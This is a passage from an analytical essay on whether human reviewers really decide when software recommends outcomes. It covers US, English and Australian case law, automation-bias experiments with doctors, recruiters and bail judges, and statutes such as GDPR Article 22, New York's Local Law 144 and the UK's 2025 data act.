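The US Supreme Court dealt with a split between formal and real authority in a long dispute over livestock fees. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture lowered the maximum fees that agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling animals. The agencies had a statutory right to a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the order. The agencies alleged that he had not read or heard any of the evidence or argument and knew only what his staff had told him.

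In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a hearing is not full if one official examines the evidence and another, who has not considered it, makes the findings, because Congress had given the duty to the Secretary of Agriculture and not to his department in general. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Hughes. The Secretary did not have to sit through the testimony. The Court allowed examiners to take evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, as long as the officer who made the findings considered and appraised the evidence that justified them.

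The problem was that the Secretary took responsibility for deciding a case he had allegedly not heard, not that he had delegated the decision. The official who heard the argument took no responsibility for the order. If that official had also made the order, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the task to him.

A welfare office divides the work in much the same way when software processes the file and a caseworker signs the denial. By the reasoning in *Morgan*, she could let the software sort the evidence, but she could not make findings from the score of 87 alone. The ruling itself probably does not apply to her, because it depended on a statute that required a full hearing and on a proceeding that resembled a trial. English law starts from nearly the opposite position. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that officials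 may ordinarily exercise a minister's powers in his name. A legislature that wants a particular person to consider the evidence personally should therefore require it in the statute.

### How to prove that someone considered a case

The livestock case went back to the trial court, where the Secretary testified. He had skimmed parts of the earlier testimony to get the gist, read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and talked to the subordinates who had handled the government's side of the case. He then adopted the findings they had drafted, changing some of the fees.

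The two sides drew opposite conclusions from those changes, according to the summary of their arguments in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938). The government's lawyers argued that the Secretary's changes to three of the most important items were evidence of independent judgment. The agencies replied that changing a few figures didn't prove he had weighed the evidence, and that he could have filled in a blank schedule without weighing it either. The justices didn't need to settle this, because they struck down the order on the ground that the agencies had never had a chance to see the proposed findings and answer them.

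The Secretary made a new order in 1939, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him at length in court about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Nobody may question a judge this way about how she reached a judgment, and Frankfurter thought administrators deserved the same respect.

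The justices could still read the order, but they disagreed about what it proved. The majority concluded that the Secretary had considered the changes in the market since 1933 and given them less weight than the agencies did. Justice Roberts, who dissented, thought the Secretary had plainly not considered the agencies' increased costs. The new order set the same fees as the old one, and all but one of its cost findings matched the old figures to the fourth decimal place.

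Under these rulings, an official must consider the evidence, but the person who loses usually cannot ask him whether he did. There is a good practical reason for this, since a caseworker who decides 10,000 claims a year would otherwise spend much of her time in court trying to explain decisions she no longer remembered. But Frankfurter's comparison with judges is a weak justification, because judges usually hear the parties in public and give reasons that an appeal court can examine, while a caseworker who clicks "deny" may do neither.

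The protection has limits. The 1933 order included a statement of "careful consideration of the entire record", but the justices held in 1936 that such a statement was not conclusive. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court accepted that courts might question officials after a strong showing of bad faith, or if the officials had made no formal findings and there was no other way to review the decision. A decision approved with only a click might well fall under the second exception.

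Australian judges have been more willing to draw conclusions from how long a decision took. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a minister had engaged in an "active intellectual process" when he cancelled two men's visas after the court had set aside his earlier cancellations. More than 700 pages had reached his office less than an hour before he decided, and he signed the two cancellations seven minutes apart, according to Migration Alliance (2017), an association of migration agents. The judges found that he had not had enough time. Donnelly (2018) agrees, but finds it paradoxical that they also took pains to show that the minister had engaged in such a process in part of his justification. A well-argued document is weak evidence of a minister's own thinking if his department could have drafted it.

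In 2019 another man, Chetcuti, argued that the minister had spent no more than 11 minutes on his visa. The Federal Court of Australia said he could try to establish this by seeking further documents about how and when the minister decided, asking the judges to draw inferences from the minister's failure to give evidence, or asking for subpoenas. The American rule would largely prevent the use of these methods. The minister spent about an hour on a later decision to cancel Chetcuti's visa, and the court dismissed the challenge to it in 2020. Spending an hour doesn't prove that the minister thought about the case, but it makes it much harder to prove that he didn't.

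### Loomis and the judge's discretion

Courts have also had to decide whether a judge who saw a risk score made the decision herself. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. It rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis argued that using the assessment was unfair, partly because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors.

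The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld Loomis's sentence. Judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must include warnings about the program's limits, including that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

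Much of this depends on whether the judge is willing to disagree with the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited official guidance that expected corrections staff to disagree with such tools in about 10 per cent of cases, and said it expected judges to use similar discretion.

The sentencing judge clearly had the power to ignore the score, but may not have had enough information to know when to do so. Justice Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that members of the supreme court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

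The evidence that the score did not determine the sentence came partly from the reasons the judge gave at sentencing and partly from his later assurance that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. That may be true, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS. But the judge gave this assurance only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people cannot very reliably tell what they would have done without information they had already seen.

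The word "determinative" is also hard to apply. If a score changes the outcome of a close case, it determined that case in at least one sense, but if it never changes an outcome, there is little point in giving it to judges. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by saying that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. But a judge who gives a score any weight relies on it to that extent. The requirement to give independent reasons is more useful, because an appeal court can assess whether those reasons support the sentence, even if the judge knew the score when writing them.

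### Five conditions for real authority

A caseworker has real authority over a denial only if she can form her own view of the claim and act on it. She generally needs the power, information, competence and time that Crootof and colleagues require before holding a human responsible, as well as freedom from penalty for departing from the recommendation. Civil statutes contain versions of these conditions, but not all five are strictly necessary, and some are much easier to prove than others.

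Any law that assigns the decision to her must give her the power to depart. This power is also the easiest to check, since a court can read her instructions and find out whether the software lets her grant a claim scored 87. She must also know she has this power, as Celantano, the tax officer in *Pintarich*, did not.

The information she needs depends on how she uses the score. If she makes her own findings from the file, she doesn't need to know how the software works. If she gives the score some weight, she needs to know at least how often it is wrong about claims like this one. In either case she needs a source of information other than the software. In the 1938 *Morgan* case, the agencies argued that subordinates who summarise evidence must present both sides fairly, so that the officer can choose between them. A caseworker who sees only a machine-written summary has the same difficulty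 as an officer who sees only a one-sided summary. The office's logs can prove which documents she opened, but not whether she understood them.

Competence isn't necessary for control in the narrow sense. A caseworker who overrode scores at random would still affect who got the benefit. Ministers decide matters in which they have no training, and voters can still hold them accountable. But if lawmakers want the caseworker to correct errors, she must be able to recognise them. A court could look at her training and at her results on test files for which the office already knows the right answer.

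A caseworker needs some time to review a claim, but no fixed number of minutes suits every claim. An experienced caseworker may see at once that the software has counted the same income twice, while a claim with conflicting medical letters could take a morning. Time is fairly easy to observe, as in the Australian visa cases, but a log of how long a file was open gives only the maximum time she could have spent on it. That is enough to show that she didn't read a 40-page file that was open for 20 seconds, but not that she read one that was open for longer.

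A determined official can depart from a recommendation even if doing so harms her career, so freedom from penalty is not necessary for final authority in every case. Across thousands of claims, however, even a small penalty will matter. Suppose that agreeing with the score takes one minute and disagreeing takes fifteen, because the office requires written reasons only when she disagrees. With a target of 60 files in a seven-hour day, she has an average of seven minutes per file, so each disagreement takes about the time allotted for two files. The office could remove this penalty by requiring reasons whether she agrees or disagrees, or by leaving disagreements out of her target. Targets and appraisal forms would be good evidence of a penalty, but the claimant would need a right to see them, and there would be no record if a manager mentioned the penalty only in conversation.

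A caseworker who meets all five conditions may still sign without reading, and how often this happens is an empirical question. The conditions guarantee only that she has the opportunity to decide. They are still useful to a court that cannot examine her thinking, because it can check most of them without doing so. A statute could require the office to prove that the conditions were met before it may treat her signature as a human decision. Putting this burden on the office would also help because the office sets her workload and keeps the records.

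### What an override rate can prove

Counting how often caseworkers override the software's recommendations is an obvious way to test whether they use their authority, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose that three offices each handle 1,000 claims, that every claim has a right answer, and that the caseworkers in each office override the software 20 times.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
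|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

All three offices have an override rate of 2 per cent. The caseworkers in office A correct every error, those in B miss nine out of ten, and those in C would do better if they signed everything unread. We therefore cannot tell from a low rate whether caseworkers are rubber-stamping or exercising good judgment, and a higher rate would be just as ambiguous.

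Even a rate of zero can be hard to interpret, because an official who signs a draft unchanged may agree with it or may not have read it. In one case before the Federal Court of Australia, a minister had signed reasons drafted by someone else, without changing them, in every decision from his appointment until March 2016. The applicant argued that the minister had therefore not personally decided to cancel his visa, but the judges dismissed the appeal.

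Aghion and Tirole point out another difficulty with counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. A subordinate who expects a refusal may not propose his favourite project at all, so his superior can have a great deal of influence without overruling him. Similarly, if developers retrain software on the caseworkers' past decisions, its recommendations will come closer to what the caseworkers would have decided, and overrides will become rarer even though the caseworkers' influence has grown. A superior may also knowingly let a proposal she dislikes stand because little is at stake. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, but neither is counted as an override.

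It would be a mistake for legislators to set a minimum override rate, perhaps the 10 per cent in the guidance that the Wisconsin judges cited. The right rate depends on how often the software is wrong, and caseworkers with a quota would have to overturn some correct recommendations whenever the software performed well.

The office would learn more by hiding the score from caseworkers in a random sample of files. If they disagree with the software in 15 per cent of those files but override it in only 2 per cent of the rest, the score is probably changing their decisions in about 13 files out of 100. Some of those changes may be for the better, so someone would have to re-examine the files to find out whether the score prevents errors or causes them.

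The office could also plant recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the caseworkers catch, as long as it withdraws the ones they miss before any letter goes out. That would distinguish office A from office B directly. An army can test munition operators this way during exercises, but it cannot plant false targets among real strikes, where operators are under more pressure and may behave differently.

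## Whether people with the last word use it

Researchers have tested doctors, recruiters, civil servants and members of the public by giving them software's advice on cases with known answers. Others have studied the records of judges who saw a risk score. In these studies, people often follow bad advice, but they also ignore good advice, and sometimes the same people do both.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite reasons or evidence against it. It can make a caseworker deny a sound claim because the software gave it a high score, or overlook a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it. The opposite failing, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice one would do better to follow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with new AI tools, and its strength seems to depend on the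 task, the interface and whether people must answer for the result. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds that the bias is hard to combat because its technical, psychological and social causes can interact.

In 2017 the English police force in Durham introduced HART, a tool that rates suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers frequently followed its recommendations, which EDPS treats as a classic case of the bias. But frequent agreement, like a low override rate, may only mean that the software is usually right, so researchers need to know what people do when it is wrong.

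### Doctors

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then with an estimate from software. The researchers looked at whether each answer was above or below 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with the software's help, the experts switched sides of that threshold to agree with the software 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in the other 38.

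The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent (38 of 560 assessments). This probably understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 include assessments where the software was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. Time pressure left the rate unchanged but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The finding about time pressure is only suggestive, because after filtering their data the researchers had too few cases for their planned statistical tests.

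Trials with language models have more often found doctors making too little use of good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises several of them. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 were not significantly better at diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 got higher scores but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) had the AI give either the first or the second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but again the doctors and the AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

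In Goh's first trial, the doctors had access to useful advice from GPT-4 but gained little from it. They may have distrusted it or not known how to ask for it. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so doctors today probably have fewer mistakes to catch, and the trial's results may not hold for current models.

Average scores can also hide what happens when the software is wrong. In a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, clinicians became less accurate when they received systematically biased recommendations, and pictures explaining the recommendations did not remove the effect. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience.

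### Recruiters and bankers

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination in hiring and lending, in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

They first recruited 528 members of the public to play applicants. To measure how well they would work, the researchers had them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To measure whether they would repay a loan, the researchers lent them 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and let them decide how much to return. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used the applicants' gender and nationality, along with age, education, income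 and an interview score. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had advice from the fair software, some had advice from the generic software, and some had none. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done. The researchers warned those with the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

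Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in about 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the software was biased. A coin toss would have matched the advice half the time, so they deferred to it very little. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it, but on average they earned no more than colleagues who had no advice.

Even so, the advice changed who got chosen. Without it, the professionals favoured women over comparable men. With the fair software this preference disappeared, and with the generic software they favoured men instead. The generic software also made them less likely to choose Italians, and the fair software didn't reduce nationality bias.

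Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That fits the low rate of agreement well, but it doesn't fully describe people who discriminated against women after receiving biased advice and a warning about it. The researchers also conclude that the professionals overrode the fair software to suit their own preferences. These professionals did act on their preferences, but no more than those who had no advice, so the experiment gives no reason to think that software strengthened prejudice.

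The experiment has limits. The professionals stood to gain only a few euros, they never met the applicants, and no manager would ask about their choices. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for the arrangement it tested, in which one person chooses quickly between two short profiles and never learns the outcome.

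In earlier Dutch experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for what they call selective adherence, which is following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In the first experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

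Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then tested civil servants, and found neither general deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. They ran this test soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The strongest evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from people who don't make such decisions for a living. If caseworkers do adhere selectively, a welfare office's override rate could look healthy because they correct the software's mistakes, but only for some groups of claimants.

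### When a reviewer improves on the software

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well humans did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scales.

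| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Together, against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where humans were better alone | +0.46 |

People usually did better with AI than without it. But if accuracy was the only goal, it would on average have been better to let the human or the AI, whichever was more accurate, work alone. Together they did better than either alone where the human was the better judge to begin with.

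Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time on both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, and people with the AI 69 per cent. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people with the AI 90 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

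Some simple algebra shows how demanding this is. Suppose that a share *a* of the software's recommendations is correct, and that the caseworker corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and overturns a share *d* of the correct ones. Her review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ad*.

If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, the caseworker must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one to improve accuracy. If she overturns 5 per cent of the correct ones, she has to catch more than 45 per cent of the errors. If better software is right 98 per cent of the time, even catching every error would not make up for overturning 5 per cent of the correct recommendations. Upgrading the software can therefore cause human review to start reducing accuracy, even though the caseworker is as careful as before.

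Results varied widely around these averages, and chance does not explain most of the variation. The experiments also predate most work with language models, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble how organisations use AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the human and the AI. Their average result was positive, but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

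The results may also depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The other four studies all used experts on tasks from their own field. This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to caseworkers. But the radiologists were experts doing a realistic task, and wrong suggestions still misled them.

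### Explanations and the order of advice

Explanations may not help reviewers notice an AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after repeated experience with the algorithm and an explanation of how it worked.

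Some explanations may help and others harm, which an average would hide. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews this research before testing whether AI models over-rely on tools in the same way, notes that explanations can increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check "Denied because of undeclared income of 4,000 euros in March" against a bank statement. A list of the 12 factors that contributed most to a score of 87 is harder to check, though it contains more information and may make the score look more trustworthy.

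Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. A caseworker who sees 87 at the top of the screen before she opens the file has no judgment of her own to defend, so she may be easier to sway than participants in the experiments where people answered first.

### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Most of their overrides were no better than random, even though bail judges decide real cases, have long experience and often know things that the software doesn't.

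These judges exercised their own judgement. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, they overrode the algorithm for 12 per cent of the low-risk defendants it would have released and 54 per cent of the high-risk defendants it would have detained. They also had information the algorithm did not use, including details of the current charges and aggravating factors such as mental health. A legislator who counted overrides, or asked whether the judges had independent information, would have concluded that human authority was working well here.

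When a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released, a problem that any review of such decisions would share. Angelova and colleagues had to develop statistical methods to estimate this from how different judges treated comparable defendants. They also measured accuracy by misconduct before trial, though a judge might release a high-risk defendant for another reason, such as a sick child at home.

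The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, in both accuracy and fairness, according to the working paper version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Some people can therefore use discretion well, but a law that lets every judge override the algorithm gives that power mostly to judges who use it badly. A court system would need years of data on outcomes to tell the two groups apart.

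Research suggests that recommendations can also change judges' decisions without giving them any new information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the risk predictions did not.

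Albright thinks the likely reason is that judges face less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official system advised release. A caseworker has the same protection when she follows the software's recommendation to deny a claim, but not when she overrides it. Judges also differed in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright found that, as a result, lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

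Such effects may fade. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool but then drifted back towards their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect this change or the opposite one, in which staff gradually stop checking a tool that seldom seems wrong.

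The best-known example of officials correcting software at work comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a screening tool to show staff the wrong risk scores for some reports of abuse or neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had other information about each family to compare with the score.

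### Reviews that take seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had to tell whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

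They changed it 23 per cent of the time. The predicted rate of switching to agree with the AI was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those who knew a little, and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker than this suggests. A change of answer counted the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The harder rounds had both a shorter time limit and more obscured pictures, so it is impossible to tell how much of the extra switching was due to time. The paper argues that low-ranking personnel would do this kind of task much as the public does,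 but soldiers would have training that these participants lacked.

Reviews at real institutions are reportedly even shorter. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to find claims where the diagnosis was not on the company's list of accepted diagnoses for the treatment. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

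Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple code-matching tool that does not use AI and speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. A patient may still have to pay the bill. In March 2025 a federal court in California allowed part of a class action over the system to go ahead.

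Cigna could argue that for some claims a doctor only has to check whether two codes match. In that case, the company made the real decision when it drew up the list, as the welfare office did when it chose its threshold, and the doctor's signature adds nothing. If a claim needs medical judgment, 1.2 seconds is too short to open the patient's file.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it and did little more than give a "stamp of approval". The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. That check would miss most of the errors, because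 a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass it.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the conditions in international law and in its own directives. The report on Cigna cites the company's own figures, but this one depends mainly on anonymous witnesses, and outsiders cannot inspect any log of how long officers took. The witnesses' accounts are detailed and consistent enough to take seriously, but they don't establish how the army reviewed targets in general.

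### What a legislator can infer

The experiments varied some of the conditions for real authority much more than others.

| Condition | What researchers varied or compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power to depart | Very little, since nearly all participants had it | People with the power use it unevenly |
| Information | Explanations, confidence levels, warnings of bias | Little or no benefit on average |
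| Competence | People's accuracy compared with the software's | Review helps most where people are better |
| Time | Deadlines for pathologists and for identifying aircraft | Perhaps larger errors, but no clear effect on how often people defer |
| Freedom from penalty | Recommendations that protect judges from blame | Decisions move towards the recommendation |

A legislator therefore cannot presume that reviewers catch mistakes just because they have the power to override, or that every reviewer is a rubber stamp. The child welfare staff and the best tenth of the bail judges are counterexamples to the second presumption. If the purpose of review is accuracy, the legislator needs to know whether the caseworkers in a particular office are better than its software at a particular type of claim, and only a test in that office can establish this.

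The evidence for protecting caseworkers' time and freedom to disagree is more indirect. None of these researchers randomly assigned officials to 14 or 60 files a day, or changed how managers appraised them, and then followed the results for a year. A caseworker who meets all five conditions will plausibly use her authority well, but this is untested. The case for a minimum time is stronger, because nobody, however independent-minded, can consider a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

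Most of these studies measured accuracy, and some measured discrimination. They offer little evidence on whether a claimant is better off for having been heard, or whether having a named official makes an agency more careful. A legislature that requires a human decision for those reasons could accept all of Angelova's findings and still keep the requirement, though the decisions would be somewhat less accurate.

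Experiments can also do little to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions it is difficult or impossible to establish what the unbiased outcome would have been. An agency can re-examine a few hundred files to estimate how often its caseworkers follow bad scores. The woman whose claim scored 87 could cite that estimate in court, but it would not prove that her caseworker had followed a bad score.

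## How civil statutes define human involvement

A claimant can rarely prove that her caseworker followed a bad score, so much depends on what the statute requires the office to do and record. Some legislatures set how much software must contribute to a decision before the law applies, while others describe what a human reviewer must do. Some reserve particular decisions for people, or require organisations to equip someone to oversee the software. The vocabulary is unsettled. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) found American bills that require "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "oversight" or "significant oversight".

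### Limits on the software's part

In their 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. That reading would let an organisation escape the article by having someone glance at each result. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating" human involvement, and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

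The guidelines don't bind courts, but a Dutch court has reasoned in much the same way. Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and it said employees had reviewed the cases. Amsterdam's district court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the appeal court found that Uber had failed to prove the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, because it had not explained how qualified they were or what they knew.

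By that reasoning, a welfare office would have to produce evidence about its caseworker to show that its denial of the claim that scored 87 was not solely automated. This helps the claimant, who has no such evidence. But the caseworker can't tell from the article or the guidelines how much of the file she has to read. And since the SCHUFA ruling, the score itself may count as the decision, in which case the caseworker's review comes too late to matter.

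EDPS recommends that an organisation treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, since accepting an output mainly because a machine produced it amounts to automating the decision. A legislature could adopt this presumption, but it would have to define heavy reliance, and frequent agreement with the software is poor evidence of it.

New York City tried to specify exactly how much influence is too much. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this description only if the employer does one of the following:

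- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human's decision.

Suppose a welfare ministry borrowed this test, and an office gave the risk score 33 per cent of the weight, and income and residence 33.5 per cent each. The law would not cover the office. But if nearly every applicant met the conditions on income and residence, the score would still determine almost every outcome, because it would be the only criterion on which applicants differed. The test also works only if somebody has assigned weights. If a caseworker looks at the score, reads part of the file and makes up her mind, probably nobody, including the caseworker, can establish which counted for more.

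Colorado's thresholds are much lower. Its 2024 act covers software that is a "substantial factor" in a decision, and the 2026 replacement covers software that "materially influences" one. Both acts still cover the score of 87 after a caseworker reviews it, unless the score was trivial to her decision. They therefore also apply to careful human decisions in which software played a modest part, though the new act's requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), concern transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

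### What New York's employers published

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates.

This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that their tools don't meet the city's test. An employer that reaches this conclusion has nothing to publish, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits also reported impact ratios (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group) above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

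Later evidence suggests that at least some employers were breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces it. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, which is unsurprising, since rejected candidates can't see how much weight a tool had. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people working under the law and found that unclear definitions had left employers, vendors and auditors to decide for themselves what it covered.

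New York's test therefore does badly on evidence and nominal compliance, even though it is more exact than "solely". An employer applies the test to itself, using facts that only it has, and avoids paying for an audit if it decides that its tool isn't covered.

### What the reviewer has to do

The UK now defines "solely" in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the relevant part of which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The score of 87 is a profile, so this factor counts against the welfare office, but Parliament did not specify how much weight to give it.

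The definition also matters for a different reason than it did under Article 22. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2026). An office may now generally let software make the decision, provided it informs the claimant, lets her make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention if she asks. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as medical records. A disability benefit decision may rely on such records, so the caseworker's involvement could determine whether a denial was lawful.

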